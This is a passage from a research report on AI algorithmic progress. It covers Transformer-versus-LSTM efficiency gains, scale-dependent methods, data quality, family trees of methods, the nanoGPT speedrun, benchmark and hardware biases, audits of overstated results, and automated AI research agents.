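| Normalisation after each layer's main operation | Normalisation before it | 1.87 |
| SGD, a simple optimiser | AdamW, a version of Adam | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding, which marks the order of words | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU, the function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm, a form of normalisation | RMSNorm, a simpler form | 1.09 |
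| One common learning-rate schedule | Another | under 1.05 |

No single change in the table doubled efficiency, and together the changes gained less than their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by reverting four components at once: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the fitted curves show a gain of only 1.33. Comparing individual training runs instead gives a gain of 2.7, still below 3.55. The steps from an LSTM to the modern Transformer also have a combined gain of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains.

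Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a car analogy. A Model T engine in a modern car might run worse than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one modern component from a recipe similarly exaggerates how much that component contributed.

Suppose an old recipe has an efficiency of 1, which falls to 0.9 with change A alone and 0.8 with change B alone, but rises to 1.3 with both. Reverting A in the new recipe makes it 1.63 times worse, and reverting B makes it 1.44 times worse. A researcher who multiplies these figures will conclude that the changes brought a 2.3-fold gain, when the real gain is 1.3-fold. A lab that starts from the old recipe and tests one change at a time will reject both. The evolutionary models describe this problem, but the experiments don't show whether any of the real components would have failed such a test.

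### Gains that grow with scale

Small tests leave most of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained. Even including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better data (3×) and better tokenizers, which split text into pieces (1.6×), the total is only about 76-fold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with compute.

They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each type. They then fitted a curve of the form

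L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

to the best results of each type. C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the modern one's advantage hardly changes with scale. But the LSTM's exponent differs enough that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over it grows roughly as C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 7. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

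The other change whose benefit depended on scale was a new rule for dividing extra training compute between a larger network and more text. Under the 2020 "Kaplan" rule, a lab with 100 times more compute would make its network about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more text. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, it would increase both about tenfold. The difference matters little at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested but grows at larger ones. Later research traced the Kaplan rule's error partly to the small size of the models tested.

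For the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the following gains.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. The first two changes together make up 88% of the total. The 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues puts the Transformer's gain at a factor of only 7.2, even at 10²⁵ operations. That calculation assumes the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. If its advantage grows with scale, the regression may have attributed the rest of its gain to the passage of time.

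The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Even if the curves are exactly right at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be 485 or 35,860 if the true difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% smaller or larger than measured. The total is within a factor of 7 of the regression's 22,000, but the ranges are so wide that this agreement only weakly supports either estimate.

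Better tuning might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. In one check, removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The experiments may also understate the gap, because all the models trained on short sequences of 128 tokens (pieces of text), and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

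### Progress depends on the reference method

The widening gap between Transformers and LSTMs explains why, in the earlier example, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year against LSTMs but not at all against ordinary Transformers. Both measurements are correct, but the comparison with LSTMs includes gains that come from growing compute alone. A search model is meant to explain discoveries, so the ordinary Transformer is the better reference. A forecaster who counts the growing advantage over LSTMs as new discoveries will overestimate how productive the search was.

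Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study to estimate how much progress in methods depended on growing compute. With the actual growth in training compute, methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, they would have improved only 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months instead of 7. Most of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the switch to Transformers.

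A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) objects to this explanation because the regression data include many models released after 2018 at different scales. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should have found no progress in those years. The objection is right in principle, but compute and release date are so closely correlated that the regression can't measure progress over short periods precisely.

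### Better algorithms or better data

Labs can also save compute by training on better data. Data recipes count as methods in this report, as architectures do, but distinguishing the two matters for understanding what the search consists of. Ho and colleagues concede that their regression can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text.

According to Epoch AI, the researcher Beren Millidge has made the best case that most of the progress came from data. Labs have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Microsoft's Phi models, an example of what synthetic data can do, may help explain Microsoft's high efficiency in the study by Mertens and colleagues.

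Some of these savings depend on which compute one counts. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. But the 3% figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers compared the effects of data and model recipes. They paired model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The researchers concluded that the two effects were mostly independent, because adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

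If the gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the experiment's joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over the six years. Some of the difference may be measurement error, because the experiment ran each combination in its grid only once and some of the gains had to be extrapolated. Even so, the difference is another reason not to multiply separately measured gains.

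The result also may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. The choice of benchmark matters too. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers and computer code, did worse than those trained on a much smaller set of web pages, perhaps because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English. Many model improvements in these years also helped keep large training runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment barely measures.

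Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by listing the known improvements. Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the correction of the Kaplan rule, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes counts better data, longer context windows, hardware-specific optimisation and new kinds of training separately. Hardware-specific optimisation can't sustain exponential progress, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

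As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests this 600-fold saving might be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible.

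Another reader of the essay objected that the Gundlach study tested only a handful of components. The reader listed more than a dozen later ones, including the Muon optimiser, and estimated Muon's gain at about twofold. One of the study's authors replied that it covers only 2012 to 2023, and that later optimisers and reinforcement learning are important but outside its scope. A co-author has also rejected the inference that data must account for whatever the study leaves unexplained.

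Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent methods both matter but doubts that either fully explains the numbers. Some studies still find very fast progress after excluding distilled models and models trained on synthetic data. But capabilities improved in the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than methods that need scale do.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. The 2024 regression and the Gundlach experiments measure how well models predict ordinary text, while Millidge's argument is about performance on useful tasks. Training on thousands of worked mathematics problems can greatly improve a model's mathematics score without making it much better at predicting web pages. Data could therefore be the main source of progress on benchmarks even if the Transformer was the main source in text prediction.

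### What a cheap test can miss

In the simplest search models, each method has a fixed quality, which a trial measures. If gains depend on scale, a trial measures the quality only at the scale of the test. Suppose variant A cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at every scale. Variant B's factor is 0.8 at 10¹⁷ operations, which makes it worse than the existing method, but the factor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A lab that tests both at 10¹⁷ operations will keep A and drop B, even though B would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 26 at 10²² operations.

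Testing each variant at 10¹⁸ operations as well would show that B's gain rises from 0.8 to 1.6 while A's stays at 1.5. But each trial would then use 11 times as much compute, so the lab could test only one-eleventh as many variants. In a Pareto pool with an index of 2, the best method it could expect to find would be about 3.3 times worse. The larger tests are worthwhile only if enough variants, like B, gain more at larger scale.

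Small tests can also make a method look too good. Forethought cites research suggesting that filtering the training data helps at small scale but becomes harmful with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought cites one estimate of 7 at 10²² operations and another of 20 at 10²⁰. Both cited studies find that the gain grows with scale, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

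Forethought compares the search for better methods to drawing from pools, with new pools opening as compute grows. It argues that improvements also become easier to recognise at larger scales. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, whereas in a small test, poor tuning could hide the difference. On this view, more experiment compute can partly replace research taste. If compute stops growing, progress might slow because no new pools open, or it might continue because the existing pools still contain many undiscovered improvements.

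The skewed distribution of gains also makes past progress a poor guide to future progress. Rare, large improvements are consistent with a pool of methods whose gains follow a Pareto distribution, but two such improvements are far too few to estimate its tail index. Estimates of the returns to research effort may also be misleading, because they usually attribute efficiency gains to researchers when larger training runs may have produced them.

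Scale dependence also means that a variant that did not help at last year's scale may help at this year's, so a lab whose budget is growing has reason to re-test some of the methods it rejected.

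## What the record of published methods shows

AI labs rarely publish the methods they tried and rejected, so outsiders studying the search have to rely mostly on papers and public code. These show which methods survived and what their inventors built on. Several teams have used papers to reconstruct family trees of AI methods. Participants in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, have logged every improvement to one training recipe since 2024.

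### Family trees of methods

A citation shows that one paper mentions another, but not why. *Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the citations in 1,030,314 AI papers from 1965 to 2025 by purpose. A language model reads each paper's introduction and methods section and gives every reference one of seven labels, four of which count as descent from the cited work. The resulting graph covers 8,155 methods and has about 9.4 million labelled links.

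| Label | What the new method does |
|---|---|
| Extends | Adds a capability or component to the earlier method |
| Improves | Makes an existing component better without changing the core |
| Replaces | Swaps an essential component for one that works differently |
| Adapts | Takes the earlier method to a new field or task |

The other three labels mark methods that the researchers used as a component, compared with their own or mentioned as background. For every link except background ones, the model must copy the passages that describe the earlier method's weakness and how the new method deals with it. A program deletes the link if those passages don't appear in the paper or if the supposedly newer method came out first.

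The language model that labelled the whole collection picked the right label 70.4% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would label all four links in a chain of five methods correctly only about a quarter of the time. The lines of descent are probably more accurate than this suggests, because confusing "extends" with "improves" doesn't change which method descends from which.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared the graph with 30 survey articles to see whether it agrees with experts. A language model extracted each survey's history of its field, and researchers corrected the results. The graph contained 91.0% of the surveys' methods. For 89.7% of the surveys' links, it had some path from the earlier method to the later one, and 92.0% of those paths had the right meaning. Given a starting method, their search program recovered 79.0% of the steps in the surveys' chains, compared with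 23.2% for a simpler search.

These are good scores, but the test is fairly lenient. A path can run through several other methods, and with millions of links some paths will exist by chance. In one example, the program correctly recovered a line of image-recognition networks from VGG through ResNet to ConvNeXt V2, but it put Caffe, a software package for building such networks, at the start. VGG doesn't descend from Caffe in any useful sense. Surveys are also an imperfect substitute for experts' knowledge, since their writers simplify history to make it readable.

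Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *LINEAGE*, define a link more narrowly. An earlier paper connects to a later one only if the later researchers used the earlier paper's method as a baseline in their experiments. The links therefore show which existing methods each new method had to beat. This is closer than ancestry to what the repeated-trials models describe. *LINEAGE* starts with 121,048 papers from 17 leading AI venues between 2018 and 2025 and builds a collection of graphs with 67,502 papers and 164,948 links.

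They then tested how well search tools could find a paper's relatives in these graphs. The best tool found only 32% of the relatives in its top 20 results. On average, the tools that searched the same collection found 28% of direct neighbours but only 7% of papers three steps away. Topic similarity is apparently a poor guide to which methods competed with each other.

A third project, *Towards Automatic Evolution Tree Generation from Citation Graphs* (Zhao, Hu and Zhao, 2026), arranges the papers cited by a survey in a tree. Its system, EvoTree, groups the papers into branches and is designed to place earlier, broader ideas above later, more specialised ones. In tests on 11 AI subfields for which people had drawn reference trees, EvoTree placed the later idea deeper than its predecessor in about 95% of cases. GPT-4o scored 96% when given only the papers' titles, so this part of the test may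 mostly measure knowledge of the textbook history.

Publication dates are a harder test. On a separate set of surveys, publication years ran consistently forward along only 31% of EvoTree's branches, compared with 32% for the best competing system. Zhao and colleagues attribute these low rates partly to noisy dates, because a preprint and its journal version can appear in different years.

### What the trees leave out

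The graphs show that a few methods have very many descendants. The Transformer gave rise to BERT, the GPT models, the Vision Transformer and DETR, which detects objects in images. In Intern-Atlas, a tenth of the methods appear in more than 2,000 papers each, while 60% appear in 500 or fewer. Models of selection with inheritance predict this kind of inequality, but it would also arise if researchers copied whatever was already popular.

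LINEAGE can't be used to determine how large the hubs are, because Wu, Fan and colleagues removed some of the evidence when they split the largest clusters. Widely used baselines had linked so many papers together that these clusters were useless for testing search tools. Of the papers that remain, 42% have no successor in the graph, though many of these are recent and may still get one.

The trees also represent recombination poorly. Intern-Atlas leaves "uses as a component" out of its lines of descent, and EvoTree allows each concept only one parent. Such a tree could show the Transformer descending from attention-based translation systems, but not where its residual connections and optimiser came from. EvoTree tries to detect papers that sit between branches and attaches them to a broader concept higher up. Given one such paper and one ordinary paper, it would rank them correctly about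 73% of the time. Counting Intern-Atlas's component links, which are stored separately, would be a better way to measure how common recombination is.

The biggest gap in the record is failed variants. Apart from a starting list of 247 well-known methods, Intern-Atlas includes a method only if it appears in the methods sections of at least three papers, so it omits a variant that one lab tried and dropped. The graph would look the same whether its 8,155 methods came from a hundred thousand trials or a hundred million. Researchers therefore can't use it to calculate the success rate of trials, which is the number most needed for the search models.

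### An open ledger of improvements

The nanoGPT speedrun is narrower but much more exact. According to the project page, *modded nanogpt*, contestants look for the fastest way to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's 124-million-parameter reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to reach it. The rules in *modded nanogpt* forbid extra compiler settings and require enough repeated runs to show statistically that the average loss meets the target. Many published comparisons lack this safeguard against lucky runs.

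| Date | Training time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes |
| November 2024 | 7.2 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| April 2026 | 1.4 minutes |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

The April figure, from Cunningham and Shetty, followed 77 records. The June figure comes from a post listed on Backlist, a site that ranks posts about AI. The latest is from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), which cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in a single step. The method retrieves n-grams, short runs of consecutive pieces of text, and gives them to the model as hints.

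Cunningham and Shetty sort some of the records by how deep the idea was and where it came from.

| Change | Origin | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, an optimiser | Original research within the contest | 21% |
| Extra connections between early and late layers | U-Net, a 2015 vision network | 8% |
| ReLU² and QK-norm, two changes inside each layer | Known techniques from other projects | 32% |
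| FlexAttention, a tool for computing attention faster | Existing software | 30% |
| New version of PyTorch, the underlying software library | Software upgrade | 8% |
| Tighter limit on the model's output scores | Adjusted setting | 5% |

The largest cuts in this table came from imported techniques, which people elsewhere could already use, whereas Muon was new to everyone. Developers have since used Muon in much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and PyTorch now includes it. The size of a record's cut is therefore a poor guide to its value to later searchers. Paired Head Attention, an attention mechanism from January 2026, is also original, but it's too early to know whether it will spread as Muon did.

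Some records don't involve a better learning method. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. Machine-learning ideas saved about 19 seconds, and engineering, such as loading data while the processors are busy, saved about 9. Both kinds of saving count equally because the contest measures time on one particular machine. AI agents have also contributed a few records. However, Prime Intellect, a company that ran such agents on the contest's optimiser track, found them better at tuning and combining known methods than at finding new ones.

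### Which model fits the speedrun

A model of repeated independent trials fits the contest very badly. In that model, the number of records grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, so 77 records would take about 10³³ trials. Contestants needed far fewer because they started from the current record-holding method and changed part of it, as in a ladder model.

The simplest ladder, in which every success brings the same percentage gain, doesn't fit either. The first 16 improvements cut the time by an average of about 15% each. The next 29, listed on Brunborg's page, cut it by an average of only 1.7% each, excluding changes in how the organisers measured time. Half of these cut it by 1.2% or less.

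Records became more frequent, however. Contestants set about 2.5 a month up to January 2025 and nearly 4 a month from then until April 2026. Jones also found more but smaller improvements in US patents, and explained them by combining thin-tailed quality with a rapidly growing number of recipes. That explanation could apply here, since each new component gives contestants more to combine. Alternatively, more people may have joined, or contestants may have learned to submit a batch of changes as several separate records. The number of failed attempts would help to decide between these explanations, but the ledger doesn't include it.

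In October 2026, the record improved sixfold. Measured in logarithms, this one improvement accounts for 30% of all progress since the 45-minute baseline. Brunborg notes that it exceeds all the earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined. A curve fitted to the shrinking improvements of 2025 would not have predicted it.

A single Pareto pool can't explain both the small steps and the big one. If improvements follow a Pareto distribution and half of all records improve the time by less than 1.2%, the chance that a given record improves it sixfold is below 1 in 10⁴⁰. It seems more natural to model two kinds of search. Contestants mostly tuned and rearranged an existing design, with falling returns, but occasionally someone changed what the design consists of. Muon and the n-gram hints both look like this second kind of search, which a model with one fixed distribution of improvements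 can't represent separately from the first.

Training in the speedrun became about 32 times faster in the 23 months to April 2026, or roughly 6 times faster per year. Including the October record, the rate is about 12 times per year. These figures happen to be close to the estimates for language models in general, but the speedrun is a poor measure of the pace of AI research, because it began from a recipe that nobody had optimised for speed and tests only one small model. N-gram hints, for example, may well help large models less, because a large model has the capacity to learn common word sequences without them.

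### Datasets that decide what survives

Benchmarks largely determine which methods are selected in the wider field, as the rules do in the speedrun, and researchers have relied on a shrinking number of benchmarks. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Most research communities concentrated their work on fewer and fewer datasets, many of which other communities had created for different tasks. Datasets from only twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

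Some concentration on shared datasets is useful, because researchers can't tell whether a variant beats the incumbent unless both are tested on the same data. If every team made its own dataset, the field could hardly select between methods. But a method may survive just because it suits the shared dataset. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the most famous image-recognition benchmark. The accuracy of existing networks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that had done better on the old test set mostly did better on the new one too. Scores on the old test set had overstated how good the methods were but still ranked them fairly well, and the ranking matters more for selection.

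That result covers only new images of the same kind, so it doesn't show that the ranking of methods on ImageNet would hold for medical scans or any other data. When a field concentrates on a few datasets, researchers rarely find out whether its rankings hold elsewhere.

### The hardware lottery

Available hardware also affects which methods succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that some research ideas win because they suit the existing hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives.

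Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had the standard procedure for training them and had applied it to networks that process images. Training consists largely of multiplications that can run in parallel, but ordinary processors did most of their work one step at a time. Graphics processors, developed for video games, could do many operations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. AlexNet's success in 2012 also depended on graphics processors. The basic idea had been available for more than two decades, and for most of that time it would have failed a fair trial.

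Suppose a new method needs only a quarter as many operations as the established one, but uses 5% of a chip's capacity instead of 40%. It takes twice as long to train, so a lab that compares training times will drop it. The new method might win on a different chip, but chipmakers have little reason to build one for a method that nobody uses. This is the lock-in that evolutionary models describe, and the chip is part of the landscape.

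The speedrun has the same bias. One of the larger cuts of early 2025, 7.6%, came partly from doing the model's last step in 8-bit numbers, which the H100 has special circuits for. On an older chip, this change might have saved no time.

It is hard to say how much AI research has lost to the hardware lottery. Neural networks eventually got suitable hardware, so researchers can see what the field had been missing. No such comparison exists for methods that never got it. A defender of the status quo can also point out that a method that runs badly on every available chip is a worse choice for a lab that has to train a model this year.

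### Improvements that vanished

Even with good benchmarks and suitable hardware, researchers can choose the wrong methods by comparing them carelessly. Several audits around 2020 suggested this was common.

Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which shrinks a trained network by removing some of its connections. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and half compared it with at most one. The reviewers could not establish how much pruning had improved over the years because so few of the results were comparable.

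Metric learning trains networks to judge how similar two items are. Researchers had compared its methods many times, but unfairly, and had often claimed to double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-ran the methods under equal conditions and found that the gains were marginal at best. Some newer papers had combined a new method with a stronger underlying network or tuned it on the test data.

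In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested published modifications to Transformer language models. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Many of those that did help were minor changes, or came from people who had worked in the codebase used for the tests. Whether a modification helps may therefore depend on details of the surrounding code that no paper mentions.

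Developers of recent optimisers had claimed that they trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual standard. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared these optimisers after carefully tuning each one, including AdamW. The best, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

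Muon's speedrun record cut training time by 21%, a 1.26-fold speedup. That is believable for a model of the speedrun's size, but the audit suggests that most of the advantage disappears in a model ten times larger. The developers of Kimi K2 and other very large models still chose Muon, and they had strong financial reasons to check that it helped. The published evidence doesn't show whether they chose it because the decline levels off, because a gain of a few per cent is worth having when a training run costs millions, or because they copied each other.

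*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar audit of reasoning models, in which many reported gains from reinforcement learning shrank or vanished under standardised testing. One popular benchmark, the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds more than three percentage points to a model's score.

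The main lesson for search models is that a method may set a published record without being better than its predecessors. Suppose each new team tunes its own method, which is worth 10%, and compares it with an untuned version of the previous one. After ten such papers, a reader who multiplies the gains will believe that the field has improved 2.6-fold, even if all ten methods are equally good. Counting papers that beat the state of the art is therefore a poor way to measure the output of a search. Still, the controlled experiments with Transformers and LSTMs found large gains, so it doesn't follow that most progress is imaginary.

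When a language model labels a link in a family tree of methods "improves", it relies on the later researchers' description of their own work. If an audit then finds no improvement, the link still correctly records what the researchers built on, but it no longer shows that selection favoured the better method.

### How much compute past innovations needed

The published record can also help to estimate how much computing power a lab needs to discover a useful method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, Barnett estimated the total compute used to develop it and the capacity of the hardware.

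Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible if a regulator had capped the compute available to researchers. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 processors would still have allowed about half of them. Barnett concludes that such caps alone would probably not slow the discovery of better methods dramatically. For example, the speedrun's contestants developed Muon on a task designed for eight H100s.

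But half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gained up to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The largest original Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, so its inventors could have done dozens of training runs of that size within the cap of GPT-2's compute. DeepMind researchers, by contrast, derived the Chinchilla rule from over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. That study would have exceeded the cap many times over, and a smaller one might have repeated the Kaplan rule's error.

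Like the family trees, the catalogue includes only methods that worked. It leaves out the compute spent on failures, which would also count against a lab's cap. If an innovation took a tenth of the permitted compute to develop, but only one candidate in a hundred succeeds, a single lab could not complete the search within its cap. In that case, a cap on each project would matter less than a cap on each lab, because many small teams could divide the failed attempts among them.

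Barnett also finds that, among innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required has roughly doubled every year. Discoveries that need little compute may be running out, as the repeated-trials models predict. If so, a fixed cap on compute would block a growing share of discoveries over time. It is equally possible that labs run bigger experiments simply because they have bigger budgets. In that case, researchers under a cap could go back to smaller experiments and lose much less.

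## Experiments in which programs search for AI methods

A program that searches for AI methods can log every variant it tries, the variant's score and whether it was kept, including the failures that go unpublished. These logs are the most direct test of models that treat AI research as a search. They show how many trials an improvement takes, how soon improvements become rare and how much the new methods differ from existing ones.

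### The search loop

These programs all repeatedly propose a variant, run it, score it, and keep or discard it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does this. People supply instructions, a starting program and an *evaluator*, a separate program that runs and scores candidates. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, and a language model writes a changed version. Only correct programs with top scores enter the database, where AlphaEvolve can pick them for later prompts.

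A database that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve can keep several populations on separate "islands", or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

Every search also has to divide its trials between refining good ideas and trying new ones. The system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* shifts towards refinement on a fixed schedule. Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, use a rule that depends on the results. Their agent refines its current idea until the gains stop, the assumption behind the idea proves false or no sensible refinement is left. It then picks an untried idea at random from a pool and restarts from an earlier version of the code that suits the new idea. They designed the rule for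 optimisation problems in fields such as logistics, but a lab could also use it for training recipes.

The choice of search strategy may not matter much. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which none of 30 fixed search strategies reliably beat a simple baseline when all had equal budgets. Toledo and colleagues' result on greedy search suggests the same. But feedback from earlier trials does help. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, GPT-5 found better training recipes when it was given earlier results than when it made the same number of proposals without them.

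Farahbakhsh and colleagues let the language model run the search by looking up past attempts in a database and deciding which to build on. On problems from mathematics, biology and chip programming, this produced better solutions for less money than systems with fixed search strategies. If the same holds for AI research, a better model will improve the choice of what to test as well as the variants.

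### Starting from empty programs

Before language models could write useful code, search programs mostly changed code at random. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether random changes and selection could produce machine-learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. It could use 65 basic mathematical operations but no ready-made machine-learning concepts. In each cycle, the system typically picked ten programs at random, copied the best of them with a random change and deleted the oldest program in the population.

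On simple tasks, the search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard training procedure. On image recognition, it found two techniques: normalised gradients, which keep the size of the learning steps steady, and averaging a network's weights over time. When training data was scarce, it found a technique similar to dropout. Human researchers already knew all of these techniques.

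Despite the name *AutoML-Zero*, the designers supplied the three-part structure, the loop that feeds examples to each program, and the scoring. They also chose tasks so small that one processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. This speed was necessary because good algorithms were as rare as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task. At these rates, 100 to 1,000 cores could test between about 10¹¹ and 4 × 10¹² programs in five days.

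No lab can run a trillion trials of a language-model training recipe. Language models make automated search practical because their training data covers much of what researchers have tried, so a far larger share of their proposals work.

### Faster training, found by agents

Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel by 23% in the training of Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that does one heavily used calculation on a chip, so training as a whole speeds up by much less. If the kernel accounts for 5% of training time, the 23% speedup saves about 1% of the total, which is still valuable at Google's scale. They also report that AlphaEvolve found a better scheduling rule, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

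Counting only the program's trials leaves out the human work behind such results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts worked for many months on the problem statements and scoring that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, which has an AI agent improve the code for training a small language model. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, the agent modifies the code, trains for five minutes, checks the result, keeps or discards the change and repeats. The human only writes the agent's instructions. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these changes also made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

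About one trial in 35 therefore succeeded, and each success brought an improvement of roughly half a per cent. If the 700 changes had been independent draws from a fixed pool, the repeated-trials model would predict only about seven records, and even fewer against a recipe that Karpathy had already tuned. The agent did better because, like the speedrun's contestants, it built on each success.

Some of the changes were hardly improvements in method. Cunningham and Shetty mention adjusted settings for the AdamW optimiser, an extra scaling factor in attention and even a different random seed, which affects a training run only by chance. But gains from chance wouldn't carry over to a larger model, so the 11% speedup suggests that many of the other changes were real improvements. Karpathy agreed that they were real but called them "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

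*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, a Stanford paper, gave language models two larger tasks. One was the speedrun's task of training a small language model to a fixed loss. The other was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model mathematics. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed 80 ideas for the language-model task or 50 for the mathematics task, and an automated system wrote the code and ran the experiments in parallel.

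| Task | Starting recipe | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Speedrun (training time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

In mathematics, students on a Stanford course set the human record with the same training time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it by simplifying GRPO and then tuning the settings. In the speedrun, the search covered only about a fifth of the distance to the human record on a logarithmic scale. That comparison is a little unfair to the search, because contestants had been building on each other's records for a year and a half.

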